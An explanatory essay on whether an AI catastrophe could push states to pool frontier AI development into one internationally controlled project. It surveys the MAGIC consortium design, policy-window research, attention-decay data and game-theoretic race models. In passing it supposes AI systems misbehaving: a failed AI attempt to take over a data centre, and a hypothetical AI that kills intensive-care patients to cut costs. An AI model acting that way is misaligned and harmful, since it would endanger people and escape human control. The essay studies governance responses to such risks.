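# Could an AI disaster lead states to pool frontier AI development?

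## What an international AI monopoly is and why a disaster might produce one

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies, the leading ones mostly American, compete to build these systems, and governments increasingly see themselves as competitors too. An international AI monopoly would replace this competition with a single project under international control, the only one in the world permitted to develop AI beyond an agreed level. To create one, states would have to pool their frontier development, either by merging it or by handing it over to a joint project. That is a much bigger step than agreeing on rules for programmes they still run separately.

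Many people who take the idea seriously doubt that governments would pool frontier AI development in ordinary times. They hope, or in some cases fear, that governments would do so after an accident, an attack or a near miss bad enough to change what they are willing to give up. The AI incidents of 2026 did not lead to a joint project, so there is no example yet of a disaster having this effect.

### Warning shots

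The usual term for such an event is a "warning shot", meaning an event short of irreversible catastrophe that makes a larger future danger from AI credible to people who doubted it. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* gives the example of an AI system that tries to take over a data centre and fails before it does much harm. The page credits the first use of the term in AI safety writing to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in his post *What failure looks like* (17 March 2019). However, the phrase is ordinary military English, and someone may well have applied it to AI earlier.

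Writers disagree about how bad an event has to be to count as a warning shot. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Warning shot* includes only global catastrophes. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?* includes anything that makes a substantial fraction of governments and researchers much more worried, even a really well-written book. The definition above falls between these, since it requires an event but not mass death. An AI catastrophe is an event caused by AI that brings mass deaths or comparable damage, but from which states can still recover. It may also be a warning shot, but not if, for instance, nobody accepts that AI caused it.

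*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes a standing objection to the idea of a warning shot, which is that people can disagree about whether an event is a warning shot or an easily patched bug, and that a definition counting only convincing events is circular. The objection is fair against anyone who predicts that a warning shot will change minds, since that definition makes the prediction true automatically. It does not settle whether governments that had changed their minds would then pool any of their AI development.

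### One design: the Multinational AGI Consortium

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) describe what a monopoly might look like. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Under their plan, a treaty would set up one highly secure facility and make it the only place allowed to train AI models using more than a set amount of computing power. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would continue as before.

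The proposed limit is 10^24 floating point operations, the elementary calculations used to train a model. Signatory governments would order cloud companies, on whose computers almost all AI firms depend, to refuse larger training runs, and would verify one another's enforcement. To make the ban last, they would also have to track specialised chips, with a directory of who holds them and export controls against countries that stay out or cheat. This looked manageable in 2023 partly because few actors could assemble enough hardware. The proposal cites an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 could, and probably about 30. It also acknowledges that as algorithms improve, the same capability takes less computation, so the consortium would have to keep lowering its threshold, and computing power might eventually stop being a useful measure.

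Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, keeps the figure and equates it with about the size of ChatGPT. The text still describes the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit as upcoming. Both papers suggest a middle tier of models that companies could build under supervision. The earlier one leaves the supervision to national authorities, while Miotti gives it to the consortium or a regulator that the consortium certifies. He also adds an emergency system with monitoring, alarms and a "kill switch" for halting training or withdrawing a model, which officials would rehearse in drills. Companies now routinely train models far above the threshold, so a state that signed on these terms today would have to ban existing practice as well as future training above the limit.

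Inside the facility, researchers would begin with systems about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and look for safer ways of building them. They would move to more capable systems only after proving the previous step safe, and would otherwise stop and wait. Security rules drawn from nuclear weapons work would include a ban on internet connections, compartmentalised teams, monitoring of employees' private lives, and prison for leaks. Singapore has been suggested as a possible neutral site. Members would share the scientific results first and the economic gains later.

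Hausenloy and colleagues admit that wide membership and tight security are in tension. They propose that many states join the ban but only a few take part in the research. Most signatories would therefore give up a technology whose development they could not observe from the inside.

### Weaker arrangements

Most international proposals for AI stop well short of a monopoly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four institutions: an expert commission to establish the risks, an organisation that sets standards and might monitor compliance, a public-private partnership to spread access to advanced AI, and a joint project for safety research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) goes further, but proposes halting frontier development rather than pooling it. It calls on states to build an "Off Switch", the legal and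 technical means of stopping frontier development on demand, and then use it worldwide. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction by default. A more modest proposal is the incident channel, a direct line through which governments warn each other of serious AI incidents.

| Arrangement | What states agree to | What becomes of their own frontier programmes |
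|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Warn each other of serious incidents | Nothing changes |
| Shared safety research | Fund or exchange work on keeping AI under control | They continue, and rivals get some of the findings |
| Inspectorate | Follow common standards and let outsiders check | They continue under inspection |
| Moratorium | Stop development above an agreed level | They stop, but each state keeps its staff, models and secrets |
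| Full monopoly | Stop everywhere except in one joint project | They merge into the project or close |

The order is rough, since a short moratorium with little checking might burden a state less than a permanent inspectorate with real powers. A monopoly also includes a moratorium on everyone except the monopoly itself. The labels can mislead too. Miotti calls his consortium a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, while Ho and colleagues cite CERN as a model for a safety project that would leave the companies' laboratories running. A minister who calls for a "CERN for AI" after an incident may therefore be proposing a plan with or without a ban on everyone else.

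### What pooling asks of a state

Pooling would require the leading state to give up its lead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote Donald Trump's line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a commission's 2024 advice that the US Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. A government that believes it must win would see pooling as giving its advantage to rivals. It would not be reassured that states behind it saw the same treaty as favourable to them.

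Secrecy is another problem, because scientists from competing countries would learn how the best systems work and keep that knowledge if the project fell apart. Hausenloy and colleagues want careful vetting before the facility shares its research, even with scientists from signatory countries, because methods for getting the same capability out of smaller models could make the largest ones much more capable if those methods spread.

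Members would also have to accept inspection, since each needs to know that the others have no hidden programme. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, though they think the great powers may share an interest in safety. Rendall and colleagues leave open whether states would tolerate the monitoring required. They add that better algorithms will probably, in the long run, let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. Inspections that begin at a few enormous data centres could then have to extend almost everywhere.

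Finally, a state would have to trust whoever governs the project, because no outside programme would be left to check it. Barnett and Scher list lasting authoritarian control among the core risks of advanced AI and rate that risk as moderate even under the worldwide halt they favour. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. An international board would raise a similar worry, and each member would have to trust that the voting rules and its own influence would last for decades. Rendall and colleagues also note that plans for a monopoly resemble the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international ownership of atomic energy, and face some of the same obstacles.

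These drawbacks are certain and come early, while the danger that pooling would avert is still disputed. The LessWrong essay *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) attributes part of the hesitation to the large gap between the harm AI does now and the harm the essay's authors fear. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* describes how its writer changed habits only after a bad blood test, and generalises: "Without a warning shot, humans tend not to act." A disaster might therefore make carrying on look more dangerous to many governments in the same week, which argument has not done. It would not directly make pooling easier, though, because an accident does not make a rival more trustworthy or an inspector less intrusive. Much of the disagreement about what a crisis would do is over whether the greater sense of danger would outweigh these obstacles.

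### What people expect a crisis to do

Some people expect a crisis to make coordination possible. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that measures that look politically infeasible today, such as pauses, limits on deployment and mandatory oversight, may become discussable only after a concrete incident. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, quotes a related argument from the researcher Ben Garfinkel that if progress is gradual, people should notice a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and presumably will not go on building systems that keep failing. Carlsmith is more guarded, noting that if the first serious warnings come shortly before highly capable systems do, the world will have little time to use them. The forum post discusses restrictions and oversight, so anyone who expects a monopoly must also argue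 that a disaster would lead states to pool development.

Pessimists think that the warnings will not come, or that governments will waste them. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists the conditions for a useful one. It has to come early enough to matter, and be visceral, sudden and outside what people thought plausible. People must blame AI for it and turn against further development, rather than embrace better AI defences. A worked-out policy has to be ready, with advocates in position. The paper tests several popular scenarios against most of these conditions and concludes that it is "quite plausible" that no warning shot will produce an adequate response.

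A third expectation is that a crisis would speed up national competition. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race as a game in which coming second is worth almost nothing. A disaster may convince the players that AI could do more shared damage than they thought, but losing the race remains as bad as before, so the pressure to deploy first barely changes. A player that rates its own chances above its rival's may even accelerate. The exception is a shock severe enough to change the payoffs themselves, for example by introducing outside liability. This path could end in what Barnett and Scher call a US National Project, in which Washington races to build advanced AI and gain unilateral control over its development worldwide. Military shocks seem especially likely to push in this direction. A rival that matched American capabilities would strengthen the desire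 to lead, according to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*.

A crisis might instead yield only narrow agreements, such as a warning line, some joint research, or perhaps a common standard. Rendall and colleagues come closest to this view, since they think that collaborative safety research might succeed even if more ambitious plans fail. No state gains when a rival loses control of its AI, so each has a reason to share what it knows about preventing that. They note that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They are not writing about the aftermath of a disaster, so extending their view to crises is an inference. It assumes that frightened governments still compete and so can accept only narrow agreements.

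Other proposals do not depend on a disaster. Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside, but sketch a route in which the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced development impose national moratoria. These become the basis of a treaty that creates the consortium. Miotti argues that governments cannot wait until the danger is imminent, because the technology improves exponentially. He also thought the conditions for regulation were unusually good, because systems were impressive enough to inspire action but not yet able to cause extinction, and computing was still expensive and concentrated enough for governments to find. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* also advises governments to act without waiting for a warning, on the grounds that a useful one is unlikely to arrive.

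## How disasters change policy, and how long the opportunity lasts

Governments often ignore a known danger for years and then act on it within months, usually because something has gone wrong. The most widely used account of how this happens comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who in 1984 described policymaking in the US federal government as three mostly independent streams.

In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem they should act on. Statistics, complaints about an existing programme or a disaster may persuade them. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities and lobby groups develop proposals, often for years, and drop the ones that look unworkable, unaffordable or unacceptable to politicians. The politics stream includes the public mood, pressure from organised interests and changes of government. A policy window is the limited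 period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Even then, someone has to connect them. Kingdon called people who do this policy entrepreneurs, and noticed that they often start with a favourite proposal and wait for a problem to attach it to.

A disaster mostly affects the problem stream. It may also change the public mood, but it does not supply a proposal. Kingdon thought that disasters rarely put a subject on the agenda by themselves, and that they are more likely to have an effect when they confirm an existing worry or follow similar events. The window closes if officials feel they have dealt with the problem, if their efforts fail and they give up, if other events replace the disaster in the news, if sympathetic people leave office, or if nobody has a usable proposal. After an AI disaster, a government that has fined a company and set up an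 incident channel with rival states may well feel that it has dealt with the problem, which would make an international AI monopoly less likely.

Kingdon was also writing about one government. States could pool their frontier development only if policy windows opened in Washington, Beijing and probably several other capitals at about the same time, with the same proposal ready in all of them.

In the 1990s Thomas Birkland defined a "focusing event" as one that is sudden, rare and harmful (or a sign of greater harm to come), and that policymakers and the public learn of at virtually the same moment. The timing matters because organised interests can normally keep an awkward issue quiet, or define it in their own way before others notice it. They cannot do this after a big oil spill, and groups that have long wanted change can use the spill to recruit supporters and demand hearings. If Birkland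 is right, the opportunity for change should open almost at once, mainly where such groups already exist, and narrow as the defenders of existing policy regroup. Some AI incidents would not fit his definition. A company that worked out what its systems did weeks before anyone else heard of it would have time to keep the incident quiet or define it in its own way.

The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public interest in a problem rises and falls whether or not anyone solves it. At first only experts and interest groups care. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which also becomes confident that a solution is close. People gradually realise what sacrifices the solution would require and who would lose by it, and many of them become discouraged or bored. Once another issue replaces it, the problem gets only occasional attention, although the agencies and programmes that governments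 set up at the height of the alarm usually survive. In Downs's cycle, then, the opportunity for major change ends largely because people learn what the change would require. Pooling frontier AI development would require very large sacrifices, and people would realise this just as negotiations were starting.

### How quickly attention fades

Researchers have measured the decline in attention mostly through Wikipedia, which publishes daily page views and whose traffic closely follows Google searches. García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2016), in *Dynamics and biases of online attention*, fitted decay curves to the page views of 206 English and 80 Spanish articles about air crashes. The first, fast phase of the decline lasted roughly three to ten days, and neither its length nor its speed was significantly related to the number of deaths. Deadlier crashes drew more page views, at least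 above about 40 deaths in the English edition, and for those crashes the size of the first peak predicted how much attention remained in the long run. A worse disaster may therefore leave more lasting interest without slowing the initial drop.

The same data give reason to doubt that an AI disaster would hold several countries' attention at once. Readers of the English edition looked up a North American airline's crash about 50 times as much as an African airline's crash with the same number of deaths. Readers of the Spanish edition paid about five times as much attention to Latin American airlines' crashes as to North American ones. An AI accident that dominates the American news for two weeks could be a minor foreign story elsewhere.

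Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, extended the approach to earthquakes, mass murders, terrorist attacks and the deaths of notable people, as well as air crashes. They followed English page views for 300 days after each event and fitted the formula

S(t) = C₁e^(−βt) + C₂t^(−α)

where S(t) is the number of views t days after the peak, as a share of the peak. The first term stands for people with a passing interest, who leave quickly, and the second for people who stay interested much longer. The typical value of β was about 0.4, which means that the passing interest halves roughly every 1.7 days and has almost gone after ten. The typical α was about 0.3, so the longer interest takes from day 10 to day 100 to halve. The second group begins to outnumber the first about 10 or 11 days after the peak, in all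 five categories.

That figure depends partly on the choice of formula, since a single power-law curve fitted slightly better for mass murders and notable deaths. Igarashi and colleagues also left out any event whose views peaked five or more days after it happened. This would exclude an AI incident that surfaced slowly or whose cause took weeks to establish.

Some events hold attention longer. *Terrorist attacks sharpen the binary perception of "Us" vs. "Them"* (2022) found that attention had nearly returned to its earlier level three weeks after the attacks on Brussels in 2016 and London Bridge in 2017. Three weeks after the 2015 Paris attacks, it was still raised and jumped again. *Memory Remains* (2016) found that after a new air crash, people also read articles about earlier crashes, which together gain more attention than the new one. It found that crashes are remembered in this way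 for about 45 years. So an AI incident that produced no policy might still add to the effect of the next one, much as Kingdon supposed.

This evidence measures curiosity, and people who look up a crash don't necessarily want a new law. But those who keep reading about it for months may include the officials and campaigners who will write one.

### How long a law or treaty can still pass

Laws and treaties take longer. The US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main banking reform after the financial crisis, in July 2010, nearly two years after the worst of the panic. Member states of the World Health Organization adopted the Pandemic Agreement in 2025, more than five years after the organisation declared COVID-19 an emergency. States moved faster after Chernobyl, adopting a convention on notifying one another of nuclear accidents five months later. Interest in an ordinary disaster would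 have faded long before any of these measures was adopted.

These are a few well-known successes, so an average taken from them would be unreliable. Treaties that governments abandoned have no adoption date to compare. But the successes do show that a measure can pass after public attention has faded. The first weeks have to produce something that continues afterwards, such as a negotiating mandate with a deadline, or an agency with a budget and staff. This fits Downs's observation that institutions outlive the alarm that created them.

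Delay can also weaken the result. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), notes that the Pandemic Agreement offers no guidance, or only non-binding guidance, on critical matters, including fair access to vaccines and long-term funding. According to the paper, crisis windows close when attention shifts, the usual political constraints return, interest groups harden their positions or a new crisis arrives. By then negotiators may still have a mandate but face little pressure to fulfil it, and the expensive clauses are the most likely to be dropped.

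Disasters that changed nothing are also easy to forget. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) looked for an effect of disasters on policy in 85 countries. Each country had scored its own progress, from 1 to 5, on 22 activities for reducing disaster risk under a UN framework. The study compared average scores for 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 to see whether countries improved more if the floods, storms and other hazards of the earlier period had been unusually frequent or severe for that country. Of the 85 countries, 63 reported some improvement. But the ones that had suffered more did not improve more, whether the measure was deaths, people affected, economic losses or the number of events, and if anything they improved slightly less.

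The scores are governments' assessments of themselves, and because they are averaged over four years, they cannot show when a law passed. Floods are also more familiar than an AI catastrophe would be. Still, the results cover many countries and are evidence against the idea that harm by itself produces reform. Boin and 't Hart (2022) review the wider research in *From crisis to reform* and conclude that crises are neither necessary nor sufficient for policy change, though they can be important precursors.

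### The contest over what happened

Similar disasters lead to different policies partly because people fight over what each disaster means. In *Crisis exploitation*, Boin, 't Hart and McConnell describe how officials and their critics each try to escape blame, strengthen their political position and advance or defend the policies they already favoured. The term "crisis exploitation" also covers people who sincerely believe that the event has proved them right.

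Boin and 't Hart place competing explanations of a disaster on a spectrum. At one end, people blame outside forces, such as the weather, a foreign power or bad luck, which leaves existing policy mostly intact. At the other end, people see the disaster as a symptom of something wrong with the system, and the most radical call for society to abandon a dangerous industry.

After a serious AI accident, people would probably disagree about the cause. The company responsible might point to a misconfigured test, since fixed. Its competitors would have a strong incentive to blame that firm's carelessness. People who already feared AI would say that any equally capable system could have done the same. Officials might suspect foreign sabotage, or find it convenient to do so. If the blame falls on one firm, the likely result is a fine, a recall or a new safety standard. Blaming the technology as a whole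 could justify limits on every developer, but it would not be enough to bring about pooling, because a government that believes all frontier AI is dangerous may conclude that it should control the most powerful systems itself.

Some advocates preparing for AI warning shots claim that the major media largely settle within 48 to 72 hours whether people see an event as one bad model or as a property of AI development. They credit this finding to the communication scholars Robert Entman and Shanto Iyengar, but the research for which the two are best known does not contain that figure. Entman defined framing as selecting some aspects of an event and making them more prominent. Iyengar showed people television reports about either individual cases or general conditions, and found that the type of report affected whom they held responsible. His experiments are good evidence that frames matter, but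 they did not measure how long the public takes to settle on one.

COVID-19 is evidence against a fixed deadline. Boin and 't Hart observe that the pandemic's length made it unusually hard for any frame to stay dominant, because each had to change as new evidence came in, and that the continuing competition between frames gradually eroded governments' early authority. A short, sharp crisis might be different. There is still a case for acting quickly. At the decay rate that Igarashi and colleagues found, about 70 per cent of the passing interest falls within three days of the peak, so a first explanation reaches many people who will never see the correction. The 72-hour rule is therefore probably sensible advice for a press office. It is probably a poor guide to how long a treaty remains possible, because legislators and negotiators are still there months later, when the investigators report.

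Slow attribution makes the contest harder. Attribution means establishing what and who caused an incident, and getting others to accept it. Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it has decided that their deaths would minimise cost and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and some relatives suspect murder. By the time an investigation finds the real cause, much of the public has moved on, and some of those still paying attention want to debate end-of-life care. This is a thought experiment, but the Wikipedia figures make it plausible, since few investigations of a complicated failure finish within ten days.

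### Preparing in advance

If the window is short and policy develops slowly, proposals need to be ready before a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft "off-the-shelf" agreements on AI now for use in a crisis. States would first settle the core of an agreement, including its scope, main obligations and wording, and a general approach to managing compliance. The rest would be divided into modules, so that governments could choose the parts that suited a crisis involving, for example, a financial failure or an autonomous weapon. Existing bodies would handle as much of the enforcement as possible. The drafts would also include agreed red lines, each of which would trigger a specific procedure if crossed. For example, if someone used AI to design a biological weapon, this would trigger a procedure for reporting the threat.

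In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, states agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of industrial gases. A full American-led draft had existed for years before political conditions became favourable. The amendment is a fair example of a ready text saving time, though no disaster was involved and the states were amending a treaty that already worked.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock make a related case for preparing governments rather than texts. They argue that institutions take so long to build that a state that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late to respond in proportion. They recommend reporting requirements for AI companies, protection for whistleblowers, testing capacity, and channels for sharing information with allies. These measures don't require agreement about what the government should eventually do. Reporting could also speed up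 attribution after an accident, because officials would already have information from the company.

Elmore thinks a more basic kind of preparation comes first, because people experience an event as a warning only if they already have a picture of the world in which it means something. She gives the example of her own reaction to ChatGPT. She knew enough about linguistics to have firm expectations about what computers could not do, and when ChatGPT did it, she left her field and started campaigning within months. Others saw the same thing and carried on. She therefore objects to waiting for warning shots, both because it means hoping for a disaster and because what the disaster achieves will depend on how many people campaigners have already persuaded, which is work they would be doing anyway. One reply is that if policy moves in sudden jumps, advocates should do some things differently, such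 as keeping staff and drafts in reserve. Elmore does not deny that there will be moments of momentum, but she argues that nobody can use them without the groundwork. Kingdon's remark about disasters confirming an existing worry gives her some support.

How much either kind of preparation helps depends on what advocates want. A duty to notify other governments of serious AI incidents is fairly easy to draft in advance. The text has to specify what counts as an incident, who must report it, to whom and how fast. A state that signs gives up little except the option of staying silent. If a crisis then makes silence look indefensible, ministers can sign the existing draft.

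Preparing an agreement in advance would be harder if it transferred national AI projects to an international body. In their Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues say that drafting can go ahead while states leave the hard questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until they approve the agreement. Those questions are modest for a notification duty, but they would make up most of a treaty creating an international monopoly. Negotiators would have to decide who holds the model weights (the files that contain a trained system), how many votes each member gets, what happens to military uses, who compensates the shareholders, and what a state may take with it if it leaves. If they leave these terms blank, states will have to negotiate them in the aftermath of a disaster, when it is hardest to do so. Terms agreed in advance will age quickly, as the computing threshold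 in the 2023 plan for a Multinational AGI Consortium already has, and a state that has since pulled ahead will want new ones. Wilkinson and colleagues do not claim that their approach would solve these problems. They say an international organisation for crisis response, along the lines of a "CERN for AI", may be feasible one day, but for now they would start by expanding the existing network of national AI safety institutes.

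The difference in size also limits Elmore's approach. She demands a pause in frontier development, which is simple enough for the public to remember and makes sense whether the accident turns out to be misuse or loss of control. A persuaded public could press its own government to order a pause. It has much less influence over whether a rival government can be trusted inside a shared laboratory, and educating the public at home would not settle the laboratory's voting rules.

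A short moratorium, lasting a fixed number of months while the leading states negotiate, looks like the easiest part of a monopoly to prepare. Leaders could announce it while people were still paying attention, and settle ownership and votes later. It resembles the route through national moratoria that Hausenloy and colleagues sketch. But the inspection arrangements would have to exist before the accident, and each government would have to believe that its rivals were not using the time to catch up.

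## Whether a disaster would weaken the incentive to race

A ready-made treaty is useful only if governments would rather sign it than keep racing. Game theorists study this choice by writing down what each side gains or loses from every combination of decisions. They look for equilibria, which are combinations where neither side could do better by changing its decision alone. The payoffs are invented, so the results are not forecasts, but they show which beliefs a disaster would have to change.

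### Why the cost of disaster can cancel out

The most pessimistic of these models is the one in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which David Tan first posted in December 2025 and later revised. Two states compete to deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower, and their expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

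V is the value of AGI, π is the probability that the deployed system is safe, S is the follower's share of the benefits, I is the leader's investment, and D is each state's loss from a global catastrophe. Tan sets S close to zero because he expects the first state with AGI to dominate the other completely.

A state deciding whether to lead compares the two lines. The term (1 − π)D appears in both, so it cancels, and the state prefers to lead whenever (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I. Suppose that AGI is worth 100, the chance of safety is 80 per cent, the investment is 10 and the follower gets nothing. If a catastrophe costs each state 200, leading is worth 30 and following is worth −40. If it costs 1,000, both values fall by 160, to −130 and −200, so leading is still better by 70.

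Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values of V at which a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. The region widens as D grows. The value of V that triggers deployment stays the same, so states don't deploy sooner, but more of the deployments are ones the leader expects to regret. Holding back offers no protection in Tan's race. Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a state that does not strike first can normally expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

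Tan's result depends heavily on how he sets the follower's payoff, which assumes that if a state waits, its rival deploys straight away at the same level of risk. If waiting made it less likely that anyone would deploy, or gave the rival time to make its system safer, D would matter again. Tan replies that he is modelling a race already under way, where the rival's acceleration is the default. That seems fair for the last stage of a race, but is less convincing for the months after an accident, when both governments may be reconsidering.

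### What a warning shot would change

Tan expects a warning shot to raise governments' estimates of D, which does not affect the comparison. It could also lower their estimates of π, which would make leading less attractive because an unsafe system brings no prize. In the example above, a fall in π from 80 to 50 per cent cuts the advantage of leading from 70 to 40. Leading is still better, as it is whenever the prize is large compared with the investment.

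A warning shot can speed up the race if each state thinks it is the safer developer. Suppose a government gives its own system an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70. It believes that going first reduces the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. That reduction is worth 20 to it if D, the harm from a catastrophe, is 200, and 100 if D is 1,000. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It gives the government most afraid of a catastrophe the most reason to hurry. An accident might also change these beliefs about who is safer. A government whose own laboratory caused the accident would find it harder to believe it was the safer developer, though its rival would probably find it easier to believe this of itself.

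Tan argues that slowing the race requires changing the payoffs themselves. One possibility is a liability that falls only on the leader. A developer would post a large sum before deployment and forfeit it for deploying without independent safety certification, whether or not any harm followed. The liability would have to be 2D to align private incentives fully with the interests of both players, and Tan admits that nobody could pay that much if D is the cost of global ruin. A smaller sum would still help. But he assumes a regulator would collect the money, and no regulator has that authority over the United States and China.

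An accident might create some of this liability by itself. If it showed that the country running a dangerous system suffers far more than its rivals, the extra harm would lower only the leader's payoff, so it would not cancel out when a state compares leading with falling behind.

The other possibility is to share the benefits. With the numbers used above and D at 200, Tan's formula implies that the follower must receive about 44 per cent of the benefits for the leader to wait as long as both states together would want. With D at 1,000, the figure is about 49 per cent. Pooling is an extreme version of this remedy, since members of a joint project would own the results together. A promise to share later is weaker, because the follower would have to trust a newly dominant state to keep it.

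Inspection has mixed effects in his account. A leader that can see its rival is years behind has time to be careful. Near the end of the race, though, a state that learns it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system.

### A worked example

In an invented example, two states compete for a prize of 100, and each would lose 200 in a disaster. If they pool, they split the prize and face a 5 per cent risk of disaster, so each can expect 50 − 10 = 40. If either races, both face a 20 per cent risk. A state that cheats while the other holds back gets the whole prize, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning it. For simplicity, the winner keeps the prize even if disaster strikes. Then an accident convinces both governments that the risk from racing is really 50 per cent.

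| What a state does | Expected payoff at 20% risk | Expected payoff at 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats while the other restrains itself | 60 | 0 |
| Pools with the other | 40 | 40 |
| Races while the other races | 10 | −50 |
| Restrains itself while the other races | −40 | −100 |

Before the accident, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other keeps the pact, a state gets 60 by racing and 40 by pooling. If the other races, it gets 10 by racing and −40 by pooling. But both would prefer pooling to a race, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The LessWrong essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects that label for competition over AI.

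After the accident, a state gets 0 instead of 40 for cheating on a partner that keeps the pact, so neither state would want to cheat if it expected the other to comply. But if its rival races, a state still gets −50 by racing and −100 by restraining itself. This is a coordination game, in which mutual pooling and mutual racing are both stable and each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

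When the rival is racing, the gap between racing and restraint is 50 in both columns, and it would be 50 at any level of risk because of Tan's cancellation. The danger does affect a state deciding whether to betray a partner. In this example, the pact becomes stable once the perceived risk from racing passes 30 per cent.

A disaster can therefore make a pact worth keeping without persuading states to join, because joining still depends on verification and trust. At 50 per cent risk, a state should join only if it sees at least a 56 per cent chance that the other will comply. The required chance is 71 per cent at 40 per cent risk, and still about 29 per cent at 90 per cent risk. Fear lowers the trust required but does not create it, as Soviet and American distrust over atomic energy in 1946 suggests.

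The joint project also has to look much safer than the race. If the accident made governments think pooled development carried a 25 per cent risk, keeping the pact would be worth no more than cheating on it.

### Where other models agree and disagree

The example is close to the model in Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. They compare the extra benefit a country can expect from accelerating alone with the shared harm expected from the risks this creates. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the benefit is larger, and in a coordination game if the harm is larger. Even in the coordination game, accelerating is the best response to a rival that accelerates.

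They also let the countries choose again in each round, with some chance that AGI arrives and ends the game. Each country can then threaten to race forever if the other cheats. This threat can sustain cooperation when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and both countries do better in the meantime under steady development than if both race. So if cheating is still tempting, a deal should be easier to sustain after an accident that comes years before AGI than after one that convinces both governments AGI is months away.

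Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also describe the race as a problem of trust. They argue that if superintelligence would bring decisive military power and states care most about survival, the race is too dangerous to run, because it raises the risks of great-power war and loss of control. People who want to race start from much the same premises. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gets a prisoner's dilemma by defining a state's security as its own capability minus a weighted measure of its rival's. That formula has no term for disaster, so a shock could change the result only if governments began to value something other than relative power.

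Two recent models go further than the worked example, because in them enough danger can make restraint worthwhile even against a rival that races. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, but a state that paused wins safely. When the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give two thresholds. Both states race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they face the same problem of trust as in the worked example. Above about 8.9 times, each state does better to pause whatever the other does.

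Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the preprint has not been peer-reviewed. Its evidence that fear of losing control of AI is rising is largely open letters, polls and safety summits from 2023 to 2025. These show concern, but they don't show that any government considers losing control nine times as bad as winning the race would be good.

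Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that continually choose how fast to advance, and say the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety improves at a fixed rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh mainly study equilibria in which firms respond to the current state of the race. If the risk is low, the only such equilibrium is racing. At moderate risk, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety. At high risk, both firms always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not.

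In Fudenberg and Koh's model, unlike Tan's, one player's restraint makes everyone safer. The most advanced system creates the danger, so the leader reduces the risk when it slows down. The worked example would change in the same way if a single racer were less than half as dangerous as two, because a state would then do better by holding back alone than by joining the race. This is plausible if the frightened state is well ahead. If it is behind, its restraint will do little about the danger from the leader's systems. Even a frightened leader may not be enough, because the laggard may race when the leader pauses if it sees a chance to overtake, as in a case Roussel and colleagues describe.

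The effect of a disaster also depends on when it happens. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader may keep racing when capabilities are already far ahead of safety, because a pause would mean a long wait during which its existing systems remained dangerous. A disaster late in the race could therefore frighten everyone without making it worthwhile to stop.

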